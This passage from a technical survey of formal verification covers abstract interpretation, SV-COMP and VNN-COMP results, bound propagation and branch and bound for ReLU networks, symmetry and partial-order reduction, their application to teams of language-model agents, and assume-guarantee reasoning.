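Astrée, from Patrick Cousot's group at the École normale supérieure in Paris, used abstraction without an automatic refinement loop. It is based on abstract interpretation, a theory of sound approximation that Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977. For each point in a program, the tool computes a set that contains every value the variables can have there. In 2003 Astrée proved that the primary flight control software of the Airbus A340, about 132,000 lines of C, was free of run-time errors such as division by zero and arithmetic overflow. The analysis took less than an hour and a half on an ordinary PC and raised no false alarms.

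That result depended on the kind of code and on a good deal of human work. The flight program repeats one fixed cycle of reading sensors and setting controls, and it neither allocates memory as it runs nor uses recursion. Simple ranges were too coarse for its digital filters, so the developers refined the analysis by hand, adding a special abstraction that encloses a filter's successive values in an ellipse. The property was also unusually easy to state, because the rules of C already define what a run-time error is. The proof covered only those errors and did not show that the aircraft flies correctly.

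GPUVerify, a tool that Donaldson developed with colleagues at Imperial College London and Microsoft Research, checks kernels, which are programs that thousands of threads run at the same time on a graphics processor. A data race occurs when two threads access the same memory location, at least one of them writes, and nothing fixes their order. Since a race involves exactly two threads, GPUVerify analyses two arbitrary threads and assumes that the others may have written anything to shared memory. One analysis therefore covers all 523,776 pairs of threads in a kernel with 1,024 threads. If a kernel has no races and synchronises only through barriers, it behaves deterministically, so the tool can also consider a single order of execution and analyse the parallel program as a sequential one.

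If each thread t writes only to location A[t], different threads write to different places, and the proof that there are no races is immediate. If thread t instead writes to A[B[t]], where other threads have filled B with distinct numbers, the kernel is still free of races. But the abstraction discards what those threads wrote, so GPUVerify reports a false alarm. An extension to GPUVerify let users describe the contents of shared memory for such cases, but they had to write the descriptions by hand.

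Only a minority of kernels depended on data in this way, and the tool handled most kernels in the public benchmark collections. Rightware, a Finnish benchmarking company, used it to verify its own suite and found a defect. Donaldson attributes the success to an abstraction made for one domain, not to a general advance in verification. In his experience, the unpredictability of the tool's solvers and of its search for facts about loops limited it more than the size of the kernels did.

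### How much software the tools can verify

The annual competition SV-COMP compares general-purpose software verifiers, many of which use abstraction and refinement. Beyer and Strejček's *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB (Report on SV-COMP 2026)* describes results on 36,402 tasks in C. Each task pairs a program with a property, for example that no signed integer overflows or that the program always terminates. The tools had 15 minutes of processor time and 15 GB of memory per task. In many categories, an answer counted only if a separate program confirmed the evidence for it.

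| Top three overall | Tasks solved | Share | False alarms | Wrong proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAutomizer | 16,550 | 45% | 7 | 3 |
| CPAchecker | 21,632 | 59% | 4 | 0 |
| Symbiotic | 16,158 | 44% | 2 | 3 |

UAutomizer won although CPAchecker solved more tasks, because a proof earned two points while finding a bug earned one, and because the scoring gave equal weight to categories of very different sizes. Mopsa, the most successful of the three medallists on systems software such as Linux drivers and an Intel security module, solved 1,920 of the 4,394 tasks, or 44%. The tasks are a benchmark collection and not a random sample of software. But automatic verifiers, though very reliable when they give an answer, evidently still fail on a large share of ordinary C programs four decades after model checking began.

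The results also show how much processor time refinement can take. Goblint, an abstract interpreter that competed only on its ability to prove programs correct, produced 10,364 confirmed proofs in 24 hours of processor time, none of them wrong. UAutomizer, which refines its abstractions, produced 11,686 in about 200 hours. A good fixed abstraction is apparently enough to prove much of what a verifier can prove.

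### Bounds on a small network

Bound propagation is abstraction for a single pass through a network. Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026), in *FAME*, use it because exact methods quickly become intractable on realistic networks. A network with one input and two ReLUs is enough to show how the main kinds of bounds differ:

h₁ = ReLU(x), h₂ = ReLU(−x), y = h₁ + h₂

This network computes the absolute value of x. For x between −1 and 1, its true output range is [0, 1].

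The simplest method, interval arithmetic, keeps a lowest and a highest value for each number. Both h₁ and h₂ lie in [0, 1], so the method places their sum in [0, 2]. The upper limit is too high because it combines h₁ = 1, which requires x = 1, with h₂ = 1, which requires x = −1. Interval arithmetic does not record that the two neurons share an input, so it raises a false alarm if the property to prove is that y never exceeds 1.5.

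Linear bounds keep some of that connection. When a ReLU's input z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, the ReLU's graph has a bend at zero. The straight line between its end points lies on or above the graph:

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l)

The four inequalities for exact search give the same limit if the on/off switch d may take any value between 0 and 1. With l = −1 and u = 1, the bounds are h₁ ≤ (x + 1)/2 and h₂ ≤ (1 − x)/2. When the verifier adds them, x cancels and leaves y ≤ 1. Neither ReLU can be negative, so the verifier obtains the exact range, [0, 1].

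Splitting makes intervals exact here too. If x is between 0 and 1, h₂ is 0 and y lies in [0, 1]. If x is between −1 and 0, h₁ is 0 and y again lies in [0, 1]. The two cases cover every input, so y never exceeds 1.

The difference between interval and linear bounds grows with depth. For example, suppose a layer replaces two numbers a and b, each between −1 and 1, with a + b and a − b. Two such layers produce 2a and 2b, which lie between −2 and 2. Intervals give [−2, 2] after the first layer and [−4, 4] after the second, so the overestimate doubles every two layers. After twenty layers, the interval is 1,024 times as wide as the true range. Linear bounds stay exact in this example because they express each number in terms of a and b. In a real network, there are ReLUs between the layers, and each can add some error to the linear bounds.

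The size of that error depends on the range of the ReLU's input. The gap between the line and the true graph is largest at z = 0, where it equals −lu/(u − l). For a range from −1 to 1 the gap is 0.5, and for a range from −0.1 to 0.1 it is 0.05. If the whole range lies on one side of zero, the gap disappears, and the ReLU is called stable. A smaller set of inputs therefore makes more ReLUs stable and reduces the error at the others.

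### Branch and bound as refinement

Branch and bound follows the same pattern as the loop for programs. The bounds are the abstraction, and when they fail to prove the property, that is an alarm. The verifier can run the real network on a suspicious input to check whether the alarm is genuine. If it is not, the verifier refines the abstraction by splitting the input set or by treating a ReLU's on and off cases separately.

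In the lock program, one new fact improved the abstraction on every path, whereas a split creates two subproblems, and the verifier has to solve both. However, the loop for a ReLU network always ends in principle, because the number of on/off patterns is finite, although the search can be exponential.

Better bounds reduce the number of splits, but there is a limit to how good they can be if the verifier approximates each ReLU separately. Another small network shows why:

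y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with x₁ and x₂ between −1 and 1

Both ReLU inputs range from −2 to 2, so the best upper line for the first is (x₁ + x₂ + 2)/2 and for the second (x₁ − x₂ + 2)/2. Their sum, x₁ + 2, can reach 3, but the true maximum of y is 2. No better convex approximation of either ReLU exists, because each line joins two points that the ReLU reaches. The error comes from bounding the two ReLUs separately. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, both output 1, but the separate bounds allow each to output 1.5.

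Bounding the two neurons together removes the error. For a fixed x₁, the sum is largest when x₂ is 1 or −1, where it equals x₁ + 1. So y ≤ x₁ + 1, which is at most 2. Branch and bound reaches the same bound of 2 with three cases. If the first ReLU is off, the second is at most 2. If the first is on, the verifier has to split the second as well, and y is at most 2 in both cases.

Salman and colleagues studied this limit in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019). They developed a common framework for the existing methods that approximate one neuron at a time, then used more than 22 years of processor time to compute the best bounds it allows. The bounds improved little for networks that classify handwritten digits and small photographs. A large gap remained between the perturbations that attacks could exploit and those that the verifiers could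 rule out. Faster or more careful optimisation of single-neuron bounds therefore could not close the gap, and verifiers had to split cases or consider neurons jointly.

*Beyond the Single Neuron Convex Barrier for Neural Network Certification* (2019) bounds small groups of ReLUs together, and *PRIMA* (2022) extends the idea to more groups and other nonlinear operations. The groups have to stay small because an exact joint bound must account for every on/off pattern in the group. α,β-CROWN also adds constraints that link neurons, including those BICCOS derives from search branches already shown to contain no counterexample.

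### The 2025 network verification competition

VNN-COMP, the annual competition for network verifiers, shows what these methods can do. Kaulen and colleagues describe the 2025 edition, in which seven tools completed the evaluation on cloud computers of equal cost. Each problem consisted of a network, a property and a time limit, and the limits for one benchmark could total at most six hours. Teams had to commit to their tools' settings before they saw the final problems. Tools earned 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and lost 150 for a wrong answer.

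The main track contained 2,699 problems in 16 benchmarks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, decided 2,575 of them (95%), proving 1,493 and finding counterexamples to 1,082. But 1,080 of the problems came from one benchmark, safeNLP, whose two networks each have a single hidden layer of 128 ReLUs. These networks classify sentences, for instance by whether a user is asking if a chatbot is human. A language model first converts each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and the proofs cover only the small network that takes the list as input. Even for these small networks, α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 647 of the 1,080 properties.

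Comparing benchmarks gives a better picture than the total. The table shows what α,β-CROWN achieved on eight of them, some from a secondary track.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Size of input set | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | Everything from −2 to 2 | 15 | 17 | 0 |
| Image generators | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | Small ranges | 9 | 12 | 0 |
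| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | Ranges of flight situations | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| VGG16 | 138 million | 150,528 | One pixel up to the whole image | 17 | 1 | 0 |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | Small change to the whole image | 137 | 38 | 25 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | Small change to the whole image | 100 | 29 | 71 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | Every colour value changes by up to 1/255 | 125 | 0 | 75 |
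| Traffic-sign networks with two-valued weights | 905,000 to 1.7 million | 2,700 to 12,000 | Change of 1 to 15 across the image | 0 | 43 | 2 |

α,β-CROWN decided all 18 verification problems for VGG16, an image classifier from 2014, but only 125 of the 200 for the vision transformers, even though VGG16 has about 1,800 times as many parameters as the larger transformer. The transformers were tiny, with two or three layers, and classified only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly.

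The VGG16 problems explain much of this, because some of them change only a single pixel. VGG16's first layer applies 64 filters, each to patches of 3 by 3 pixels, so one pixel can affect at most 9 × 64 = 576 of the layer's 3.2 million outputs, and the rest are constant. The affected area grows in later layers, but the verifier starts with a very small problem inside a very large network. A proof about one pixel earns the same ten points as a proof about all 150,528 colour values, so the score of 18 out of 18 does not mean that verifiers can handle arbitrary small changes to full-size photographs.

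The two benchmarks also differ in how their problems were selected. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the vision transformer benchmark, removed images on which a standard attack succeeded and images that simple linear bounds could already verify. The 125 proofs therefore come from the harder images that were left, and the share of all images that a verifier could handle would be different.

Architecture also affects how hard a network is to verify. A ReLU has one bend, but attention in a transformer multiplies numbers that both depend on the input. For two numbers between −1 and 1, even the tightest convex upper bound on their product allows the value 1 when both are 0, where the true product is 0. Attention then applies a softmax, which involves exponentials and a division. Still, some of the image generators in the second row are vision transformers. Only five numbers vary in those problems,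 and α,β-CROWN solved all of them.

Parameter count is a poor measure of difficulty even for plain ReLU networks. The lattice networks have up to 67 million parameters, but many of their weights are zero and they have only two inputs. Another benchmark, Relusplitter, makes problems harder by rewriting the network so that stable ReLUs become unstable, without changing what the network computes. For example, if z always lies between 1 and 3, ReLU(z) is z. But z also equals ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z) + 2, and the inputs to both of these ReLUs can be positive or negative. On a mixture of original and rewritten problems, α,β-CROWN solved 171 of 220 and no other tool solved more than 77. The number of unstable ReLUs predicts difficulty better than the number of weights, and it depends on the input set as well as the network.

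The competition exposed wrong proofs too. All 50 problems in the SoundnessBench benchmark have counterexamples that ordinary attacks tend to miss. α,β-CROWN found one for every problem, but NeuralSAT reported 12 of the false properties as proved, and CORA, a tool from the Technical University of Munich, reported 18. On the CIFAR-100 benchmark, NNV reported 190 proofs, far more than any other tool, and came first under the strictest scoring rule. NNV includes a statistical method for large networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees. When the organisers allowed a tolerance of one millionth for rounding differences between machines, 19 of the 190 properties had counterexamples, and NNV's score on the benchmark fell to zero.

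These figures may no longer be the best available. The *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation* (Wooding, 2026) scheduled the next edition's results to be presented in Lisbon on 24 and 25 July 2026.

### Merging neurons

Bound propagation keeps all the neurons and approximates what each one does. An abstraction can also reduce the number of neurons, much as SLAM reduced the number of variables. Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz proposed a way to do this in *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (2020). To prove an upper limit on an output, their method replaces several neurons with one that pushes the output at least as high. If the smaller network stays within the limit, the original does too. If the smaller network exceeds the limit on an input where the original doesn't, the verifier separates some of the merged neurons and tries again.

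How well this works depends on how similar the neurons are. Suppose h₁ and h₂ lie between 0 and 1, and the output is the sum of these two neurons:

ReLU(h₁ − 0.5h₂) and ReLU(0.9h₁ − 0.5h₂)

The merged neuron takes the larger of each pair of incoming weights, which gives ReLU(h₁ − 0.5h₂), and counts twice. Its contribution is at most 2, close to the true maximum of 1.9. Now suppose the neurons are ReLU(h₁ − h₂) and ReLU(h₂ − h₁). Their sum never exceeds 1. Merging them gives ReLU(h₁ + h₂), which loses the cancellation that kept the sum small, so counting it twice gives a limit of 4.

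The method also has to distinguish neurons that raise the output from neurons that lower it. It splits a neuron that does both into separate copies, so the preparation can make the network up to four times larger before merging begins.

Elboher and colleagues build on a different method, taken from CORA, that merges neurons whose outputs have similar ranges on the given input set. It removes the neurons and adds the range of their combined effect to the next layer. If a neuron's output always lies between 0.40 and 0.42 and its outgoing weight is 3, it contributes between 1.20 and 1.26, so replacing it with that range loses little precision. If its output can be anything from 0 to 1, the replacement adds an uncertainty of 3 to the next neuron's input. This kind of merging therefore also works best for small input sets.

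Elboher and colleagues are mainly concerned with proof. A certificate for the small network is not enough, since a bug in the merging step could make the abstraction miss some behaviour of the original. They therefore produce two certificates, one showing that the small network satisfies the property and one showing that its outputs cover those of the original. To avoid wasting work on abstractions that are too coarse, the procedure looks for the certificates only after an ordinary verifier has found that the property holds for the small network. Marabou's proofs can grow exponentially with the number of neurons because they record every case split, so Elboher and colleagues expect merging to shorten them considerably. They present the work as a foundation and leave the measurements for later.

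### Why variables drop out more easily than neurons

To check the lock program, a verifier needed to know only whether two variables were equal, and could ignore all the others. Real drivers have thousands of variables that never influence a lock. A verifier can often identify them from the program's text by tracing which values flow into which tests. If no chain of assignments and tests connects a variable to the property, the verifier can drop it without losing precision. It can also drop all such variables at once, because if none of them is connected to the property individually, they cannot affect it together.

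A trained network offers few opportunities of this sort. In a fully connected layer, every neuron feeds every neuron in the next layer, so almost everything influences the output a little, and these small influences add up. Boumazouza and colleagues encountered this problem when they looked for pixels that can vary without changing an image's label. Changing either of two pixels alone may leave the label the same, but changing both may alter it. A tool therefore cannot test pixels one at a time and then let all those that pass vary together.

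Linear bounds solve this by giving each pixel a worst-case contribution that the tool can add to the others. Suppose a wrong label trails the right one by 1.0 point, and three pixels can raise the wrong label's score by at most 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3 points. Any one of them can vary freely without changing the label. The first and third can vary together, since their sum is 0.9, but the first and second add up to 1.1, so the tool cannot guarantee that the label stays the same. If the bounds are too loose, the tool cannot guarantee this even when a single pixel varies.

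An abstraction that removes neurons from a trained network is sound only if it bounds the effect of the removal on every permitted input. Engineers often remove many neurons with little loss of accuracy, but accuracy is an average over test examples. A neuron that matters for one image in ten thousand has almost no effect on that average, but it may determine whether the property holds.

When the input set is small enough, a verifier can remove some neurons without approximation. A ReLU that is off for every input in the set contributes nothing, and one that is always on is linear, so the verifier can merge it into the next layer. Katz and colleagues could therefore ignore many of the 300 ReLUs in an ACAS Xu network. But the simplification holds only for the chosen inputs, and a different region needs a new analysis. By contrast, when SLAM found that a lock did not depend on the contents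 of a data packet, the result held for every packet.

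## Symmetry and independent actions

Partial-order reduction and symmetry reduction skip only the parts of the search that provably repeat other parts. They leave the system unchanged, so unlike abstraction, they raise no false alarms. Researchers developed both around 1990, mainly for systems in which many processes run side by side.

### Steps in either order

Suppose one process sets x to 1, another sets y to 1, and both variables start at 0. The states (x, y) form a diamond:

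```
            (0, 0)
     x = 1 /      \ y = 1
       (1, 0)    (0, 1)
     y = 1 \      / x = 1
            (1, 1)
```

Both orders lead to (1, 1), so a model checker can follow one side of the diamond and skip the other. With n such steps there are n! orders and 2^n states, but a single order visits only n + 1 states. For ten steps, the checker can follow one order instead of 3,628,800 and visit 11 states instead of 1,024.

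Partial-order reduction applies this to independent steps. *Symbolic Partial-Order Execution for Testing Multi-Threaded Programs* (2020) restates the usual definition of independence. In every reachable state, neither step may enable or disable the other, and if both are possible, the two orders must lead to the same state. Adding 1 to x and adding 2 to x are independent, but adding 1 to x and doubling it are not, because starting from x = 1 they give 4 in one order and 3 in the other. Two requests for the same lock are not independent either, since whichever comes first blocks the other.

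A checker may skip an order only if the differences between the intermediate states do not affect whether the property holds. If the specification requires that x is never 1 while y is 0, only the left side of the diamond violates it, so a checker that followed only the right side would miss the bug. The checker must also avoid postponing a step forever while it goes round a loop.

It can be hard to tell which steps are independent. Two writes through pointers commute if the pointers point to different memory locations, but establishing that may require analyzing the whole program. If the checker can't establish independence, it has to explore both orders. *Dynamic Reductions for Model Checking Concurrent Software* (2016) tests for independence during the search rather than beforehand, and applies the reduction only where the test succeeds.

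Model checkers such as SPIN and VeriSoft have used partial-order reduction successfully, according to *Software Model Checking with Explicit Scheduler and Symbolic Threads* (2012). But Donaldson points out that the reduced state space is typically still exponential in the number of concurrent components.

Steps that only nearly commute can also reduce the number of orders to explore. *Approximate Partial Order Reduction* (2016) includes a model of three rooms, each of which makes one decision per round, in any order. Over eight rounds there are 6^8, or about 1.7 million, orders. The method explored one of them and added a margin large enough to cover the rest. This took a millisecond, whereas exploring every order from just one starting state took 434 seconds.

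### Interchangeable components

In a mutual exclusion protocol, each process is idle, waiting or using a shared resource. If all the processes run the same program and each can communicate with every other, it makes no difference which process is in which condition. A state in which process 1 is using the resource and process 2 is waiting behaves like the state with their roles exchanged. A checker that has explored one can skip the other, so it only needs to record how many processes are in each condition.

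A symmetry is a rearrangement of the states that preserves the initial states, the allowed steps and the facts used in the property being checked. Two states belong to the same orbit if a symmetry maps one to the other, and the checker explores one state from each orbit. *Efficient Symmetry Reduction and the Use of State Symmetries* (2010) explains that the resulting smaller system agrees with the original on a broad class of properties, not only safety properties.

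How much this saves depends on how the components are connected. In a ring where each process passes messages only to the next, the symmetries are the n rotations. *A linear time algorithm for the orbit problem over cyclic groups* (2014) gives the example of four processes in the states (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), which are rotations of each other. No rotation turns either into (1, 0, 1, 0), because its two 1s are not neighbours. If any permutation of the processes were allowed, all three would be equivalent.

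The table counts all combinations of processes with three conditions each.

| Connections | Symmetries | States to explore, 10 processes | States to explore, 20 processes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every process to every other | n! | 66 | 231 |
| One-way ring | n | 5,934 | 174,342,216 |
| No symmetry | 1 | 59,049 | 3,486,784,401 |

Donaldson describes the savings as factorial for a fully connected protocol, linear for a ring, and zero without symmetry. The factorial is an upper limit. Ten processes have 3.6 million permutations, but the saving here is only about 900-fold, because swapping two idle processes does not produce a new state.

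*Model Repair via Symmetry* (2022) notes that the property being checked must be symmetric, as well as the system. "No two processes use the resource at once" treats all processes alike, but if the property is "process 3 never uses the resource", the checker may exchange only the other processes. The checker also has to recognise equivalent states, and *Techniques for Distributed Reachability Analysis with Partial Order and Symmetry based Reductions* (2009) points out that it must do this for every state it meets. Sorting the processes by condition is enough if they are fully interchangeable, but with other kinds of symmetry the comparison can take a lot of computation.

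If all components follow the same few templates, one proof can cover any number of them. *SMT-based Safety Verification of Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) studies claims such as "two agents are never in the restricted area together" without fixing the number of agents.

### Symmetry in a trained network

Swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, does not change what the network computes. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) notes that a layer of d neurons has d! such relabellings. An ACAS Xu network has six layers of 50 ReLUs, so about 8 × 10^386 relabelled versions of it compute the same function, far more than its 2^300 on/off patterns. This symmetry does not shorten a proof. Each relabelling is a different point in the space of possible weights (*Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter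 Spaces*, 2025), and a verifier works with only one point, the trained network. The verifier has to cover a set of inputs, and relabelling the neurons removes none of them, just as renaming the wires on a chip removes none of its states.

A symmetry of the function itself can reduce the work of verification. The network ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) gives the same output for x and −x. To prove that the output never exceeds 1.5 for x between −1 and 1, a verifier only has to check x from 0 to 1. This works because the same bound applies to x and −x, and the input range contains both. The symmetry would save nothing for inputs between 0.9 and 1.0, because that range doesn't contain their negatives.

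Many robustness problems resemble this last case, since they concern small changes to one image. If an image classifier always gave a photograph and its mirror image the same label, a proof about one would also hold for the other. But the mirror image is usually not among the small changes to the original, so the first proof would be no easier. A sound proof also needs the symmetry to be exact, and training on mirrored photographs only makes a network treat the two versions similarly.

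Designers can build an exact symmetry into the architecture. Ordinary language models are sensitive to the order of inputs such as the options in a multiple-choice question. *Set-LLM* (2025) replaces the parts of a language model that record the order of such inputs, and proves that the new model gives the same output for every order. For a prompt made of eight interchangeable passages, a verifier could then check one order instead of 40,320. But the passages can still contain any text, and dividing by 40,320 leaves more than 10^4995 of the 10^5000 possible 1,000-token prompts to check.

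### Vehicles on similar paths

Symmetry has been more useful for closed loops, because the laws of motion are themselves symmetric. An aircraft that flies towards a waypoint behaves the same way wherever the waypoint is, apart from a shift and a rotation. To verify such a system, a tool computes, for each stretch of the route, a set containing every state the vehicle can reach. This takes a lot of computation, whereas shifting and rotating a set the tool already has takes little.

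In *Multi-Agent Safety Verification using Symmetry Transformations*, Sibai, Mokhlesi and colleagues (2019) used this to share results between up to three vehicles with the same dynamics. Computation time fell from 0.52 to 0.19 minutes for three vehicles with simple linear dynamics, and from 15.5 to 10.6 minutes for three aircraft. None of the vehicles had a neural controller, and none reacted to the others. The tool computed each vehicle's reachable sets separately and then checked whether they overlapped, but the times do not include this check.

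Neural controllers appeared a year later in *SceneChecker* (Sibai, Li and Mitra, 2020), which verified single vehicles following plans with up to 520 segments. The tool represents many similar segments by one. This also merges the obstacles near those segments, which can cause false alarms. When it does, the tool splits the group, as in abstraction refinement. For a car with a conventional controller on the longest plan, SceneChecker took 4.5 minutes, while DryVR, the tool it used to compute reachable sets, took 95 minutes on its own.

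The neural controllers steered a car and a quadrotor. The quadrotor's network had two hidden layers of 20 neurons and chose among eight commands. Its input was the difference between the quadrotor's state and the planned path, so its output stayed the same when both were shifted together. Rotating both did affect the output, because training had not made the network treat all directions alike. Sibai and Mitra's team fixed this by wrapping the network in code that rotates each situation to a standard direction, runs the network, and rotates the command back.

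| Segments in the quadrotor's plan | DryVR alone | SceneChecker, shifts only | SceneChecker, shifts and rotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 | 5 min | 1.9 min | 4.0 min |
| 458 | 46 min | 16.7 min | 14.0 min |
| 520 | 55 min | 5.3 min | 8.1 min |

The best speed-up for a neural controller was therefore about tenfold, compared with about twentyfold for a conventional one. Using more symmetry did not always help, because larger groups of segments caused more false alarms.

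These results show little about verifying neural networks themselves. DryVR treats the controller as a black box and uses simulations to estimate how far nearby trajectories can drift apart, so its guarantee is statistical. Sibai and colleagues also tried two tools that analyse the network itself. Verisig needed about half an hour or more for fewer than five segments, and NNV computed sets that were too loose to be useful. SceneChecker also relies on the user to supply correct symmetries and does not check them. Its developers left interacting vehicles and symmetry between vehicles to future work.

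### Teams of identical agents

Teams of language-model agents seem well suited to both reductions because they often consist of many copies of one model. There appears to be no published study that applies either reduction to such a team, so this assessment is based on reasoning from the definitions, supported by experiments done for other purposes.

Agents that share weights are symmetric only if exchanging two of them, along with their contexts, pending messages and permissions, leaves the team behaving as before with the roles reversed. The agents' contexts may differ, just as one process may be idle while another waits. Names are a bigger problem because a symmetric protocol may test whether two names are equal but may not give priority to the lower number, and nothing prevents a language model prompted with "you are agent 1" from doing so.

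Parsaee, Talebirad and colleagues (2025) observed this in *LoopBench*. They placed identical agents on a ring with an odd number of nodes and asked each to choose one of two colours, avoiding those of its neighbours. If all agents start with the same colour and follow the same deterministic greedy rule, they switch together forever. Agents running OpenAI's o3 broke out of the loop by waiting a turn. In a small additional trial, a GPT-5.1 agent proposed that the agent with the smallest number should switch while the others stayed. This rule breaks the symmetry of the system, whereas waiting at random preserves it because any agent might be the one that waits.

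Even perfect symmetry would help little. It would shrink the state space of ten agents by a factor of at most 3.6 million, the number of ways to permute them, but ten contexts of 1,000 tokens have 10^50000 combinations. Symmetry reduction worked so well in the mutual exclusion protocol because each process had only three conditions.

Partial-order reduction fails when agents affect each other. Two agents that edit separate files and exchange no messages are independent. If both send a message to a third agent, the order of arrival changes that agent's context and possibly everything it does afterwards. The order of reads and writes to shared memory can matter in a similar way. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (Khan, 2026) describes an agent that reads a travel date of 14 June and spends several seconds drafting a booking. Meanwhile the user changes the date to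 21 June, but the agent still books 14 June. Approximate reduction is unlikely to help, since a small change in a prompt can lead to a very different action.

Some restrictions would bring the missing conditions back:

- **Protecting shared data.** If an agent locks the data it reads until it has finished writing, no other agent can change them in between, and the checker can treat the whole operation as one step. In Khan's tests this took up to 1.6 times as many tokens with GPT-4o and up to 2.3 times as many with Claude Sonnet 4.5.
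- **Ignoring the order of messages.** If the receiving agent used an architecture like that of *Set-LLM*, two messages that arrived before its next step would have the same effect in either order.
- **Leaving the text out of the model.** *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) describes verification that records only a few facts about an agent, such as whether a user has logged in, and lets the language model produce any output at all. Agents with the same permissions are then interchangeable again, and each has few states. The proof can cover only what the surrounding program enforces whatever the language model does.

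Developers would still need to know which tool calls are independent. Calls that only read data usually commute, but *Optimizing Agentic Workflows using Meta-tools* (2026) relies on human experts to identify equivalent sequences of calls. *De-Linearizing Agent Traces* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) infers the dependencies between steps statistically from records of past runs. This method can make agents faster, but a proof could not rely on it, because the records may not show a dependency that matters only in rare cases.

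A workflow language can instead make the dependencies explicit from the start. *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (Bollig, Függer and Nowak, 2026) presents a language in which a developer writes one program for the whole team, and a compiler derives a separate program for each agent. Calls to a language model are opaque steps that use only the agent's own variables. In one example, a reviewer and an executor work on a plan at the same time and report to an orchestrator. If the orchestrator read messages in the order they arrived, the result could come before the critique and leave the workflow stuck. The compiler therefore adds a message indicating whether to expect a critique, and the orchestrator always reads any critique before the result. The reviewer's and executor's steps now commute, provided that their tools share no data, and one chart represents every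 order in which they might run.

Bollig and colleagues proved that the derived programs never deadlock, meaning that the agents never get stuck waiting for one another. They checked the proof with the proof assistant Lean. The result holds whatever the language models write, so it cannot show that the critique is good. Showing that would require a contract stating what the reviewer must deliver, and a way to prove that the reviewer delivers it.

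## Assume-guarantee reasoning between components

An assume-guarantee contract is a claim that a component behaves in a certain way, provided its surroundings meet a certain assumption. In that workflow, the reviewer's contract might be that it reports every step that deletes data, provided it receives the whole plan. If every component has a contract, a verifier can check the components one at a time, and the computation needed may grow with the sum of their sizes instead of the product. The contracts must be short and true, and together they must imply the property we want of the whole system. A suitable contract for a camera network or a language model is often easy to write but very hard to prove.

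### The basic rule

Suppose a system consists of components M₁ and M₂, P is the property to prove, and A is an assumption that M₁ makes about M₂. The rule is:

If M₁ ensures P whenever A holds, and M₂ ensures A, then M₁ and M₂ together ensure P.

M₂ ensures A whatever M₁ does, so A holds in every run of the combined system. M₁'s assumption is therefore always met, so P holds too.

If M₁ and M₂ have a million states each, the combined system can have 10^12 states. If a transition system with ten states can express the assumption A, checking M₁ together with A involves at most 10 million combinations, and so does checking M₂ against A. But if A needs a million states, each check can be as large as the original problem. Choosing M₂ itself as the assumption always works when P is true, but doesn't reduce the work. A useful assumption is an abstraction of M₂ that keeps only what P depends on.

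*Learning to divide and conquer* (Păsăreanu, Giannakopoulou and colleagues, 2008) gives the example of a communication channel. A sender accepts an input, passes it to a receiver, and waits for an acknowledgement before accepting the next. The receiver produces an output for each item and then acknowledges it. The property to verify is that inputs and outputs alternate, starting with an input. The sender can't ensure this alone, because a receiver that acknowledged an item without producing an output would let the sender accept two inputs in a row. The sender can ensure it if the receiver produces at most one output per item and acknowledges an item only after producing its output. The receiver meets this assumption, so the property holds.

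### Circular assumptions

In many systems each component relies on the other. Suppose M₁'s contract is to keep x at 0 as long as y is 0, and M₂'s is to keep y at 0 as long as x is 0. If both values start at 0 and each component reads the other's value from the previous step, both stay at 0 by induction, because the values at one step guarantee the values at the next. But if the components are two wires that copy each other instantly, x = y = 1 also satisfies both contracts, because each contract's assumption is false.

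Even with a delay, promises that something will eventually happen may not ensure that it does. If two agents each promise to reply once the other has written, both can keep their promises and wait forever.

Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018) note in *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* that sound circular rules use induction over time, the formulas to be checked, or both. Another way to keep a circular rule sound is to end the chain of assumptions with an unconditional claim. In the circular rule that Păsăreanu and Giannakopoulou's team tested, M₁ ensures P under one assumption, M₂ ensures that assumption under another, and so on, until M₁ ensures the last assumption unconditionally.

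Systems that steer by camera have this kind of circular dependency. The network is accurate only in situations that resemble its training images, such as those near the middle of the lane, and the vehicle stays near the middle only if the network is accurate. Induction over time can handle this by showing that if the estimate is good enough now, the vehicle will still be in a familiar position when the camera takes the next picture.

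### Learning the assumption

Engineers originally wrote assumptions by hand. When Henzinger, Qadeer and Rajamani applied assume-guarantee reasoning to large verification problems in *You assume, we guarantee* (1998), they found that its success depended critically on building suitable abstract modules.

In 2003 Jamieson Cobleigh, Dimitra Giannakopoulou and Corina Păsăreanu automated this step with L*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin had designed for learning an unknown finite automaton from queries and counterexamples. The automaton to learn here is the weakest assumption, which permits every behaviour of the surroundings under which M₁ satisfies P. A model checker supplies the answers:

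1. For a given sequence of actions, the checker runs M₁ against that sequence alone and reports whether P can fail. The learner collects these answers in a table.
2. When the table is complete enough, the learner builds a candidate A from it. The checker tests whether M₁ ensures P under A. If not, A permits too much, and the learner corrects it with the counterexample.
3. The checker tests whether M₂ satisfies A. If so, the rule proves P.
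4. If M₂ violates A, the checker replays the offending sequence on M₁. If P fails, the system has a real bug. Otherwise A was too strict, and the learner relaxes it.

For the communication channel, the learner first proposed that the receiver never produces any output. This candidate failed in step 2, because the sender could then accept two inputs in a row. The second candidate, the assumption given above, passed both checks. The process always ends, after at most n − 1 wrong candidates if the weakest assumption has n states. It often stops earlier with a stricter assumption that is good enough.

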